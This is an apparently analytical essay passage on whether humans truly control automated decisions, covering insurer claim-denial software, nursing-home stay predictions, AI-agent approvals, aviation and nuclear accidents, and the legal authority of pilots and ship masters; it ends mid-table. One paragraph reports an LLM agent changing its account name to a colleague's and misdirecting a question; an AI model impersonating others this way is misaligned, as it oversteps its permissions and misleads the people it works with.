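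### Doctors' signatures at Cigna

The US health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to review claims for certain tests and treatments after the patient has had them. Software compares the procedure with the diagnosis. If they match, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of its doctors for a decision.

Citing internal company documents, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used this process to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared these cases.

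At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours in total. A doctor might have studied a few claims carefully and signed off on the other denials without review, but the average limits how many. If examining a claim properly takes two minutes, the doctors can have examined at most 1% of them, or at most 12% if it takes only ten seconds.

Cigna disputes the account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, it calls the allegation of 1.2-second reviews inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna has also said publicly that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost services, that the company automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews this way, and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

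The 94% figure covers claims that the software approved without a doctor. To measure what the doctors contributed, we need the number of claims flagged for denial that they decided to pay, which Cigna's statement doesn't include. That number could be close to zero even if every denial was correct, because a doctor may have nothing to add to a simple comparison of codes. A person can also exercise real control by deciding once that a test is unnecessary for a certain diagnosis and then applying that rule to thousands of claims, but then most of the control belongs to whoever wrote the list, and the signature on each denial adds little.

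State law may be why Cigna keeps the signature anyway. According to ProPublica, many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The two sides disagree about whether Cigna's doctors did more than satisfy the letter of such rules.

Appeals are a weak check on the denials, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. ProPublica described a patient for whom Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test, even though the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the patient's record and found the test justified. This single case doesn't show how common such mistakes were.

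ProPublica later reported much higher figures for a different Cigna process, in which patients in its Medicare Advantage plans ask for approval before treatment. They appealed about one in five denials and won about 80% of those appeals, so around 16% of all denials were reversed. We can't apply the 80% rate to PxDx or to denials that nobody appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an appeal can succeed because it includes information that the first reviewer didn't have.

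The lawsuit is unlikely to settle the dispute soon. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, the two sides were still questioning witnesses, and the court had set the trial for November 2027.

### Targets for nursing-home stays

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, has a tool called nH Predict that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation. Unlike the Cigna doctors, who allegedly didn't look at the cases, staff using nH Predict reportedly did look and disagreed with its estimates, but had to keep close to them.

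NaviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), which summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by the AI Incident Database, the first target dates from 2022 and the second from 2023, and case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that she was fired for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork, so it isn't clear how much the target contributed.

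How restrictive the target was depends on whether NaviHealth applied it to each stay or to an average across patients. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, described a patient whose predicted stay was 16.6 days. One per cent of that is four hours, so a limit on each stay would have left a case manager with practically no discretion. In *Denied by AI*, their entry for the Online Journalism Awards, the reporters call it an "overall target", which sounds more like an average. With 100 such patients, the predicted total would be 1,660 days and the permitted difference about 17, so a case manager could give eight patients two extra days each. To give a ninth the same, she would have to send another patient home early.

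On either reading, the target also makes the evidence about the tool's accuracy unreliable. If staff discharge patients on the predicted date, actual stays will match predicted ones whether or not the patients were ready to leave. The override rate will also be low because the employer set it in advance.

UnitedHealth says the tool doesn't decide coverage. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the company said only medical directors make these decisions and that they follow Medicare's criteria. It repeatedly told STAT the algorithm was merely a guide.

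A medical director can have the final say and still rarely depart from the estimate. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when other employees argued that a patient needed more time. In the 16.6-day case, a medical director cited the estimate two days before the denial and said that the patient had recovered enough to leave. The director used the estimate as part of the argument, but may also have assessed the recovery independently.

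Patients and their families have sued UnitedHealth. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company set the 1% target to limit its employees' discretion. In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), they also allege that the company forces nurses and doctors to follow nH Predict exactly. UnitedHealth denies that AI took the place of its medical directors.

### Approving what an AI agent does

Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a *Financial Times* column in *The Straits Times*. This gives the senior engineers authority, but to judge how much control it gives them, we would need to know how many changes they reject and how many faulty ones they let through.

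A high approval rate is compatible with excellent oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent changed its own account name to the colleague's instead of looking him up. It then sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

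The agent took 98 actions, and only those two changed anything outside it. If a person had had to approve every action, a perfect supervisor might have refused the renaming and the misdirected message and allowed the rest, for an approval rate of 98%, while someone who clicked "yes" without reading would have scored 100%. This is a simplification, because refusing the first of the two would have changed what the agent did next. If most requests are harmless, the approval rate hardly distinguishes a careful supervisor from a careless one, and it would be more useful to know whether the supervisor refused the few requests that mattered.

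Failed runs often contain evidence that an attentive person could find. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The faults typically entered about a fifth of the way through, long before any visible symptom, so a person who checks only the final result sees the problem late. But a language model did the classifying, and the study didn't measure human reviewers. People can miss a defect even when a simple check would expose it, as the coding experiment described earlier showed.

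### What the companies' figures leave out

| | Volume | Time per case | How often people change the result | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline crews | Thousands of flights a day | The whole flight, though some failures allow only seconds | Nine flights in ten differ from the plan first entered, for many reasons | Can take over, but some airlines favour automation |
| Polish job centres | Almost 350 towns and cities | Too little for detailed review, according to AlgorithmWatch | Just under 1% | Allowed, but clerks feared supervisors |
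| Cigna's PxDx | Over 300,000 denials in two months | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes | Unknown for claims flagged for denial | Doctors can decline to sign; reported monthly scorecards on speed |
| nH Predict | Not established | Not established | Unknown; reported target of staying within 1% of the prediction | Reported discipline for missing the target; company says medical directors decide |

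The columns aren't strictly comparable, since a flight involves many decisions and a PxDx denial involves only one. Still, the airline crews have far more time and more visible influence than the reviewers in the other cases reportedly have. Unlike an insurance doctor, they also share the consequences of a mistake.

Cigna and UnitedHealth have mostly answered their critics by describing who has the authority to decide. This doesn't show how often their doctors disagree with the software, how often those disagreements are right, or what happens to the doctors afterwards. A company-wide average wouldn't be enough either, because one careful department could hide several that accept everything the software recommends.

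Companies that run driverless taxis could easily publish figures with similar gaps. If a company reports that its cars seldom ask remote staff for help, the figure covers only the problems that the cars detected. A car that stops and asks for a route around roadworks gives the remote assistant time to think. A car that drives towards an obstacle it hasn't detected sends no request, so the figure looks better than it should. A safety monitor in the car might notice the obstacle, but would have only seconds to act. To judge how effective either overseer is, we would need to know about the dangerous situations in which nobody intervened as well as those in which somebody did.

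When people supervise a partly automated car for months, the car's log can show how often they brake, but it's hard to determine from the log whether they needed to brake or were just nervous. The log may also contain no trace of a hazard that both the car and the driver missed. Somebody would have to compare it with video of the road to find out.

Some of the missing information about nH Predict may come out in court. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that a March 2026 order covers performance evaluations and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors. Those records could show whether staff were penalised for departing from the prediction, but not which patients needed to stay longer.

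## Accident investigations and what the operators could have done

Company records seldom show what a reviewer knew when she approved a decision. Accident investigators can often find this out, because they recover second-by-second recordings, interview survivors and rerun events in simulators. They investigate mainly to prevent future accidents. The French air accident bureau, BEA, says this at the front of its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), on the loss of Air France flight 447, and adds that it doesn't intend to apportion blame. When investigators list an operator's action among the causes, they aren't finding her guilty of anything.

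### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 am on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as designed. A relief valve also opened to release pressure, but it jammed open, and the reactor's own cooling water began to drain out through it.

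The operators didn't know this. A light on their panel went out when the system sent the valve the command to close, whether or not the valve had closed. No gauge showed how much water covered the core, so they had to infer it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling circuit. Because the water was escaping through the top of that tank, the tank stayed full while the core ran short. Their training had taught them that a completely full pressuriser was dangerous, so within about five minutes they cut back the emergency pumps supplying the water the core needed.

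The operators had time to correct the mistake. The core stayed covered for roughly the first hour and a half. Anyone who suspected the relief valve could have closed a second valve behind it, but nobody did for more than two hours. According to Elish, the reactor went without adequate cooling for over sixteen hours, and more than a third of its uranium core melted.

Elish writes that the operators lacked "sufficient information or authority" to correct the fault. They lacked information, but it is hard to see how they lacked authority, since they overruled an automatic safety system on their own judgement. They would have done less damage if they had been unable to control the pumps.

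A second fault was that somebody had left valves on the backup feedwater line closed after a test two days earlier. The control panel had indicator lights for these valves, although Elish writes that no indicator showed their position. Operators testified that a maintenance tag was hanging over one of the lights. The president's commission on the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, heard that there were never fewer than 52 alarms lit in that control room. Staff didn't systematically check the valves when shifts changed. The operators found the closed valves after eight minutes, and the commission thought the delay had mainly added to the confusion. Still, because the panel had these lights, some of the responsibility moves from its designers to the managers who let people run the plant this way.

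The Kemeny commission concluded that the equipment at Three Mile Island was good enough for the accident to have stayed minor "except for human failures", and that it became serious because the operators cut back the emergency water. The commission also blamed the operators' training, their unclear procedures, the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake in 1977, when their relief valve stuck open. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to warn its customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

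Elish recounts that less than two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it "primarily on human error". In May, an Associated Press story said that the operators had turned a minor accident into a major one because they couldn't tell what was happening, and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. The commission didn't contradict these stories about what the operators had done, but it explained much more fully why trained people had done it.

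### Air France 447, 2009

Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, with two copilots at the controls and the captain resting, when the autopilot switched off. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, and all 228 people on board died. BEA reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders:

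| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up; the stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 11 s | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot selects full power and pulls up |
| About 1 min | All three airspeed displays agree again |
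| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns |
| A few seconds later | The stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | Impact |

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the pilot flying mostly raised it.

BEA describes an Airbus's autopilot as separate from its flight control computers, which turn movements of the stick into movements of the control surfaces and limit what the pilot can command. In the aircraft's ordinary mode, called *normal law*, these limits apply even when the pilot is flying by hand, so she can hold the stick fully back and the aircraft still won't stall. Elish instead writes that in normal law the autopilot's decisions override the pilot's.

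When the airspeed readings disagreed, the flight control computers switched to *alternate law*, which does not protect against stalling. The copilots now had to fly by hand, and a pull on the stick that would have been safe a minute earlier could stall the aircraft. BEA lists the difficulty of understanding the switch to alternate law as one possible reason they ignored the stall warning.

The engines responded throughout, and the control surfaces moved as the pilot commanded. The copilot who wasn't flying saw that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. BEA judged his corrections imprecise but sufficient for the short term. They had begun to help, and two seconds before the continuous warning started, the nose was coming down and the angle of attack was under five degrees.

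They also had a little time. If they had kept the aircraft roughly level at a sensible power setting for a minute, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required, their displays would probably have started working again. Instead, the aircraft left its safe range of flight in less than a minute.

The crew had much less information about what was wrong. The computers had detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent but displayed no message that made this clear. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows a pilot where to steer, kept disappearing and coming back, and may have led the pilot at the controls to think his inputs were right. The display didn't include the angle of attack. The aircraft was shaking, and the copilots had learned that this could mean it was flying too fast or too slowly, although on the A330 it happens only near a stall.

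The stall warning then became misleading. The direct cause of its silence was low measured airspeed, though Elish attributes it to the extreme angle of attack. Below 60 knots, too little air passes the sensors, so the system treats the angle readings as invalid and the warning stops. When the pilot finally pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm. This can't explain the original mistake, because by then the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it.

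Both copilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year, but neither had been trained to handle it, or to fly by hand, at high altitude. Airline pilots do most of their manual flying during take-off and landing, and in six months the pilot flying had logged only 18 take-offs and 16 landings in 368 hours. According to BEA's evidence, the crew had never had the chance to learn the relevant skill, whereas Elish cites a suggestion that reliance on automation had eroded their skills.

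BEA listed the pilot's inappropriate inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall among the causes. But it also concluded that the design of the warning and airlines' pilot training don't reliably produce the response that the safety model depends on. Earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings had also failed to apply the procedure, and nobody had noticed the pattern and corrected it. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this type of probe, and the first aircraft received its new probes the day before flight 447 left Rio.

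The press coverage fits Elish's theory less well than she suggests. She expects people to blame operators immediately after an accident, before inquiries finish, but her example is CNN's story on the final report, published three years after the crash. Nobody could say what the pilots had done until an underwater vehicle brought up the flight recorders, 23 months after the accident. CNN's headline said the pilots "failed to react swiftly", but the passage Elish quotes starts with the ice. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), a trade story published the same day as CNN's, quoted BEA, which listed the airspeed failure first and the pilot's inputs second. One trade story doesn't show how most newspapers covered the report, but readers could find the fuller explanation immediately.

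### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The copilots of flight 447 had a procedure for the failure they faced, but the pilots of the first 737 MAX to crash were trying to counteract software that their manuals didn't describe.

The software, called MCAS, moved the aircraft's tail surface to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack was too high. It relied on a single sensor. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down for nearly ten seconds, then do so again five seconds after the pilot corrected it. In October 2018 the captain of Lion Air flight 610 countered it more than twenty times before handing over to his first officer, who soon lost control. In March 2019 MCAS began pushing the nose down in the same way on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

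*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) attributes the accidents partly to commercial pressure. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system on its KC-46 military tanker was enough evidence of safety, although the two versions differed in important ways. The tanker's version, for example, compared two sensors.

Boeing also assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and begin to correct it within about four seconds, even if they didn't know what was causing it. They could then flip two switches to cut power to the motor moving the tail surface. During development, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. After the crashes, US investigators criticised Boeing for not testing how pilots would respond when the same sensor fault also set off several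 other warnings.

On paper, this made the pilot a safety backup with a few seconds to respond. Bainbridge thought that responding this fast required extensive practice at the very least, and crews couldn't practise for a system that Boeing had left out of the manual.

The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing had issued a bulletin after the first crash. They used the cut-out switches. But by then the aircraft was flying very fast, with the engines still near take-off power, and they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air on the tail. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. Their American and French counterparts agreed that it had started the sequence, but objected that the final report included too little about the crew's handling of speed and power.

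In its first public response to the Indonesian investigators' preliminary report on flight 610, Boeing pointed out that another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before and had used the cut-out switches. This was accurate, and it encouraged readers to ask why the flight 610 crew hadn't done the same. Boeing didn't mention that neither crew's manual had described the software.

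### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her previous movements, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the car's path. Uber hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact.

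Even then the car didn't brake hard, because Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to prevent erratic driving. It had also switched off the Volvo's built-in braking system while its own software was driving. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but hadn't designed the software to alert her in time to respond.

The car was doing about 70 km/h, the same speed as the Volvos on the test track described earlier. At that speed, it can stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in about 1.2 seconds, so a driver who saw Herzberg as soon as the sensors detected her would have had over four seconds to start braking. A person may not have seen her that early in the dark, but the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator was looking down towards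 her phone, as she had done for about a third of the trip, and looked up roughly a second before the impact.

The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of effective measures against complacency. In late 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record events on a screen, and no longer had a colleague beside her who might have objected to the phone. The vigilance experiments give good reason to expect attention to lapse in such a job, but they don't account for her use of a phone, which Uber's rules forbade.

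The first headlines focused on the car, and later ones on the operator, after a video was released that showed her looking down. Elish quotes the Tempe police chief, who said within days that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator. Two months later, the board's preliminary report described the disabled braking. The chief had identified a real failure by the operator, but before investigators had established what the car did.

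### US Airways 1549, 2009

On 15 January 2009, a US Airways Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet, shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport, and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger took the controls from his first officer. He first considered returning to LaGuardia and then considered landing at an airport in New Jersey, but decided he couldn't reach either. About three and a half minutes after the bird strike, he landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

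All five conditions for real control held here, some of them barely:

- The crew knew what was happening almost at once, because they saw the birds and felt the engines lose power.
- They had just enough time for one decision, though not for the checklist, which its authors had written for a double engine failure at high altitude.
- The flight controls worked. The captain helped to ensure this by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before the checklist called for it.
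- He had nearly 20,000 hours of flying experience.
- He was free to refuse. Controllers offered him runways, and he turned them down without having to justify himself to anyone.

The National Transportation Safety Board used a simulator to test the pilot's decision to ditch in the river. Pilots who turned for a runway immediately after the bird strike reached it in about half of the attempts. Only one attempt included a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, and in that attempt the pilot did not reach the runway. The board concluded that ditching had given the people on board the best chance of survival.

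The aircraft's automation also helped. The generator kept the flight controls in normal law, and in the last seconds the stall protection limited how far the captain could raise the nose. Flight 447 lost this protection less than five months later. A captain can have decisive authority over an aircraft even while its computers restrict his commands, as long as he can still make the choice that matters.

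Early accounts credited the captain and called the landing a miracle. The board praised the crew's decisions and teamwork. It also credited the cabin crew, the nearby ferries and the luck that the aircraft carried slides that doubled as rafts, which the route didn't require. The public focused on the person at the controls after this success, much as it had after the failures.

### When the operator did make a mistake

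Elish's argument invites the objection that some of these operators really did get it wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island cut off water that the core needed, a pilot on flight 447 held the nose up through a stall warning, and the Uber operator wasn't watching the road. Each could physically have prevented or reduced the harm. The five conditions help to show how much that counts for:

| | Knew what was happening | Had time | Had means that worked | Had the skill | Was free to refuse |
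|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | No | Yes, over an hour | Yes | Trained to do the wrong thing | Yes |
| Air France 447 | No | About a minute | Yes | Not at high altitude | Yes |
| Lion Air 610 | No | Minutes, in short bursts | Yes, but not obvious | Partly | Yes |
| Ethiopian 302 | Partly | Very little | Not at high speed | Partly | Yes |
| Tempe | No, was looking away | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
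| US Airways 1549 | Yes | Just enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These answers are judgements, and some are debatable. But the operators in all these cases had permission to act. In each case that ended badly, they at first misunderstood what the machine was doing or weren't watching it, and more authority wouldn't have helped.

Operators can lack information for very different reasons. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that operators act in good faith and make the best judgements they can with the information they have. This is a sensible starting assumption, and it fits the control room at Three Mile Island and the cockpit of flight 610. It fits Tempe badly, because the operator could have had the information by looking up. Her control was limited, but she can still be blamed for neglecting the control she had.

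The accidents differ in whether a typical colleague would have done better. At Three Mile Island, one probably wouldn't have, because the crew at Davis-Besse had made the same mistake. Flight 447 is less clear, because other crews had also failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed but hadn't stalled their aircraft. In Tempe, an operator who obeyed the ban on phones would probably have seen Herzberg in time.

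An operator's fault doesn't clear anyone else. The Volvo might have stopped before hitting Herzberg if Uber had left the car's own braking system on, even with nobody watching. It might also have stopped if the operator had been watching, even with that system off. A headline that names only one cause can be true and still give a poor idea of how to prevent the next accident.

### Hindsight and the flights nobody investigated

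Investigators know how the accident ended, and this affects which signals look important to them. Everyone who reads about flight 447 knows that the stall warning was genuine. The copilots had heard two short bursts of it just as their instruments were failing, and BEA thinks they may have taken these for false alarms. Knowing what was coming also made a difference in the simulator tests of flight 1549, where pilots who knew in advance that they would have to turn back had 35 seconds that Sullenberger didn't.

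The same problem affects criticism of managers and designers. Kroll and colleagues argue that organisations usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters and failed to act on them. The unsent warning about relief valves and the decision to replace the Pitot probes both support this. But investigators search for warnings that preceded an accident and have no reason to collect the many that led to nothing, so we can't tell from their reports how easily a manager could have picked out the serious warning beforehand.

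Accidents are also a biased sample of an operator's work. If a control-room operator notices a stuck valve and closes it after two minutes, there is no accident for a presidential commission to investigate. Because accident reports include only the cases operators failed to rescue, they might look much the same whether operators rescued a failing system 99 times out of 100 or only once.

Flight 1549 is an exception because the loss of both engines is investigated even when everyone survives. The Lion Air flight on the day before the first 737 MAX crash is more typical. Its crew faced the same faulty sensor and undocumented software, but had an extra pilot in the cockpit who was travelling as a passenger. They tried the cut-out switches, regained control and flew on to Jakarta. Their written report was incomplete, and mechanics cleared the aircraft to fly. Hardly anyone would have heard of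 their flight if the next one had landed safely.

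## The final authority of pilots and ship masters in law

The pilots in these accidents were free to overrule the machine because aviation law gives final authority to one person on board, the *pilot in command*. The *master* of a merchant ship has similar authority. Most of the rules that grant this authority don't mention automation.

### What the rules contain

The main US rule for pilots, 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may break any of the general flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires. She must then explain the deviation in writing if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks.

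A captain who smells smoke may turn back without waiting for permission from air traffic control. She must normally keep to the route the controller cleared, but this is one of the rules she may break in an emergency. She might have to write a report about it the next day.

The international counterpart, *Rules of the Air* (2024) from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, makes the pilot in command responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not". This covers a captain whose copilot or autopilot is flying. The pilot in command may depart from the rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary, and a separate clause gives him or her final authority over the aircraft. The rules apply without exception over the high seas, but elsewhere the rules of the country below prevail if the two conflict.

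IMO (1989), the UN's shipping agency, wrote in its guidelines that a ship's master had "overriding responsibility" for its safe operation, and that companies should give him the authority to do his job. IMO's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (1993) puts authority first. A company has to establish in its safety management system that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility" to make decisions about safety and pollution. The company should also name someone ashore who has direct access to top management and monitors the safety of each ship.

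The strongest protection is regulation V/34-1 of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. IMO's *Resolution MSC.153(78)* (2004) added the regulation with effect from July 2006. Nobody, including the owner and the charterer (the business that hires the ship), may prevent or restrict a decision that the master considers necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. The test is "the master's professional judgement", so an owner can't justify interfering by arguing that another master would have sailed.

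Some countries protect a ship master's decisions in their own laws. In the UK, *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* protected decisions necessary for safe navigation. The US ship security rules, as published by FindLaw, also protect decisions about security, so a master may refuse cargo or keep people off the ship unless the government has authorised them to board.

### Protection and responsibility

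These rules can protect the person in command from pressure by the company, and they can make that person answerable for what happens. They do so to different degrees:

| Rule | Stops the company interfering | Makes the commander responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 91.3 (US pilots) | Not expressly | Yes |
| ICAO *Rules of the Air* | Not expressly | Yes |
| SOLAS V/34-1 (masters) | Yes | No |
| ISM Code (masters) | Partly, through the company's own system | Yes |

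Regulation V/34-1 places a duty on everyone except the master, whereas the US pilot rule places responsibility on the pilot and never mentions her employer. A captain whose airline presses her to take off with an engine that may be faulty can cite her final authority, but the rule contains no penalty for the airline. Other rules do place some responsibility on airlines. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) makes airlines on international routes responsible for operational control, which includes decisions to start or end a flight.

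According to Elish, US courts have consistently treated the pilot's authority as the "ultimate designation of liability". A captain therefore can't expect to escape responsibility by showing that the computer was flying. This is fair if she could have corrected the computer. Otherwise, her authority has become little more than a way for others to blame her.

The ISM Code was meant to extend responsibility beyond the master. According to IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2026), one reason for the Code was to create "a genuine link" between companies and the responsibilities of operating ships.

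### Orders from shore

CHIRP, a British charity that collects confidential reports of hazards, published a complaint about ships on short sea routes. The reporter wrote that some hire contracts require the master to berth with the ship's right-hand side to the quay, regardless of wind and tide, and that masters had damaged their ships attempting this. A master who called for extra tugs faced "an inquisition", and the contract let the charterer have a master removed from the ship for refusing to berth this way.

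A clause like this conflicts with regulation V/34-1 if the master believes the manoeuvre would endanger lives. But a bad berthing often only dents the hull, and the charterer could argue that the regulation doesn't cover such minor damage. The ISM Code is broader, since it covers safety decisions in general. Neither text gives a dismissed master his job back, and he may find it hard to prove why he lost it.

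CHIRP's evidence is one anonymous complaint, though the charity adds that conflicts between commerce and safety "are not uncommon". Ship insurers seem to agree that masters feel the pressure. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *Guidance notes for videos* acknowledges that some masters may be reluctant to use their overriding authority "for fear of possible repercussions", and advises managers to promise them support. Insurers pay for many of the accidents that result when masters give in, so they have good reason to want masters to refuse more often. Neither source estimates how many masters give in.

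A master's job description can itself contain the conflict. A ferry company's *Job Description Master* (2025) gives the master ultimate authority on board and lets him make any decision he considers necessary for safety. It also makes him the owner's direct representative and requires him to protect the owner's interests. On most days he can do both. But if fog comes down when the car deck is full, cancelling the crossing may protect the passengers and lose the owner a day's fares.

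The Cayman Islands Shipping Registry's *ISM SMS Reviews* (2026) requires companies to include an "explicit, unequivocal statement" of the master's overriding authority in a crisis. A master can show this statement to an impatient charterer, but disputes about berthing and tugs usually arise before there is any crisis. It is also much easier for an inspector to check that the statement exists than to check whether anyone dares to rely on it. Inspectors would learn more by asking how many times masters refused an instruction last year, and whether those masters still work for the company.

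A master can thus exercise his authority over an ordinary safety decision in practice, but doing so can have serious consequences for him. He knows what the wind is doing, he has time to think and the ship responds to his orders. Of the five conditions for real control, only his freedom to refuse is in doubt.

### Limits built into the controls

An aircraft's computers can also limit a pilot's authority. Besides preventing a stall, the normal law described earlier stops a modern Airbus from banking beyond 67 degrees or pulling more than about 2.5 g. Boeing chose softer limits for its 777. The control wheel becomes heavier as the aircraft banks past about 35 degrees, and the control column becomes heavier close to a stall, but a pilot who uses enough force can go further.

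Boeing's design appears to fit the phrase "final authority" better. Its defenders can point to a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at roughly 5 g, twice the aircraft's design limit. The 747 was badly bent, but it landed in San Francisco with everyone alive. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have made the recovery slower, perhaps too slow. But the aircraft went into the dive because it rolled over after an engine lost power, and a limit on bank might have prevented that.

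A pilot who can exceed every limit can also break the aircraft by mistake, and Airbus's defenders can point to American Airlines flight 587 as an example. In 2001 its first officer pushed the rudder pedals back and forth so hard after take-off that the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. The aircraft was an older Airbus without the later computerised controls.

Hard limits can even give a pilot more useful control. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back at once and get close to the steepest climb available, because the computer prevents a stall. A pilot without this protection has to find the edge of the stall by feel and hold the aircraft there, under great stress and with only seconds to act. Comparing the two manufacturers' accident records can't settle the argument, because their aircraft differ in many other ways.

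The more serious objection to hard limits is that they depend on sensors. In October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its data units sent false angle-of-attack readings. The flight control computers acted on them and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first the aircraft didn't respond. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted more than 110 people injured and traced the episode to the faulty unit and a weakness in the computers' software.

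A Lufthansa crew faced a more persistent version of this problem in November 2014. Two of their A321's angle-of-attack sensors froze after take-off from Bilbao, and the stall protection pushed the nose down until the aircraft had lost about 4,000 feet. The captain could stop the descent only by holding the stick well back. After consulting the airline's engineers by data link, the crew switched off one of the units that supplied air data. This put the aircraft in alternate law, a control mode without that protection, and they continued to Munich. Airbus then told crews flying its aircraft how to do the same.

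The Lufthansa crew therefore had final authority, but to use it they had to know which switch would disable the protection. They had time to ask. The pilots of the first 737 MAX to crash also had suitable switches, but did not know which ones to use.

Physical limits, such as the point at which a wing stalls, have always constrained pilots, whatever their legal authority. Engineers now set some limits too, years before the flight. Within those limits captains can still exercise their authority, as Sullenberger did over the Hudson. If the sensors are wrong, the engineers' decision overrides the captain's until she finds the switch that disables the limits, and the law holds her responsible during that time too.

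### Obeying the machine over the controller

In one situation, the rules require a pilot to follow a computer even if a human controller disagrees. Most airliners carry a collision avoidance system, usually TCAS. When two equipped aircraft get dangerously close, their units exchange signals so that one commands its crew to climb and the other commands its crew to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were converging at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. One Swiss controller was handling two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had shut down the main telephone lines and part of the system that should have warned him of the conflict. Germany's accident investigation bureau, BFU, reconstructed the last 43 seconds:

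| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
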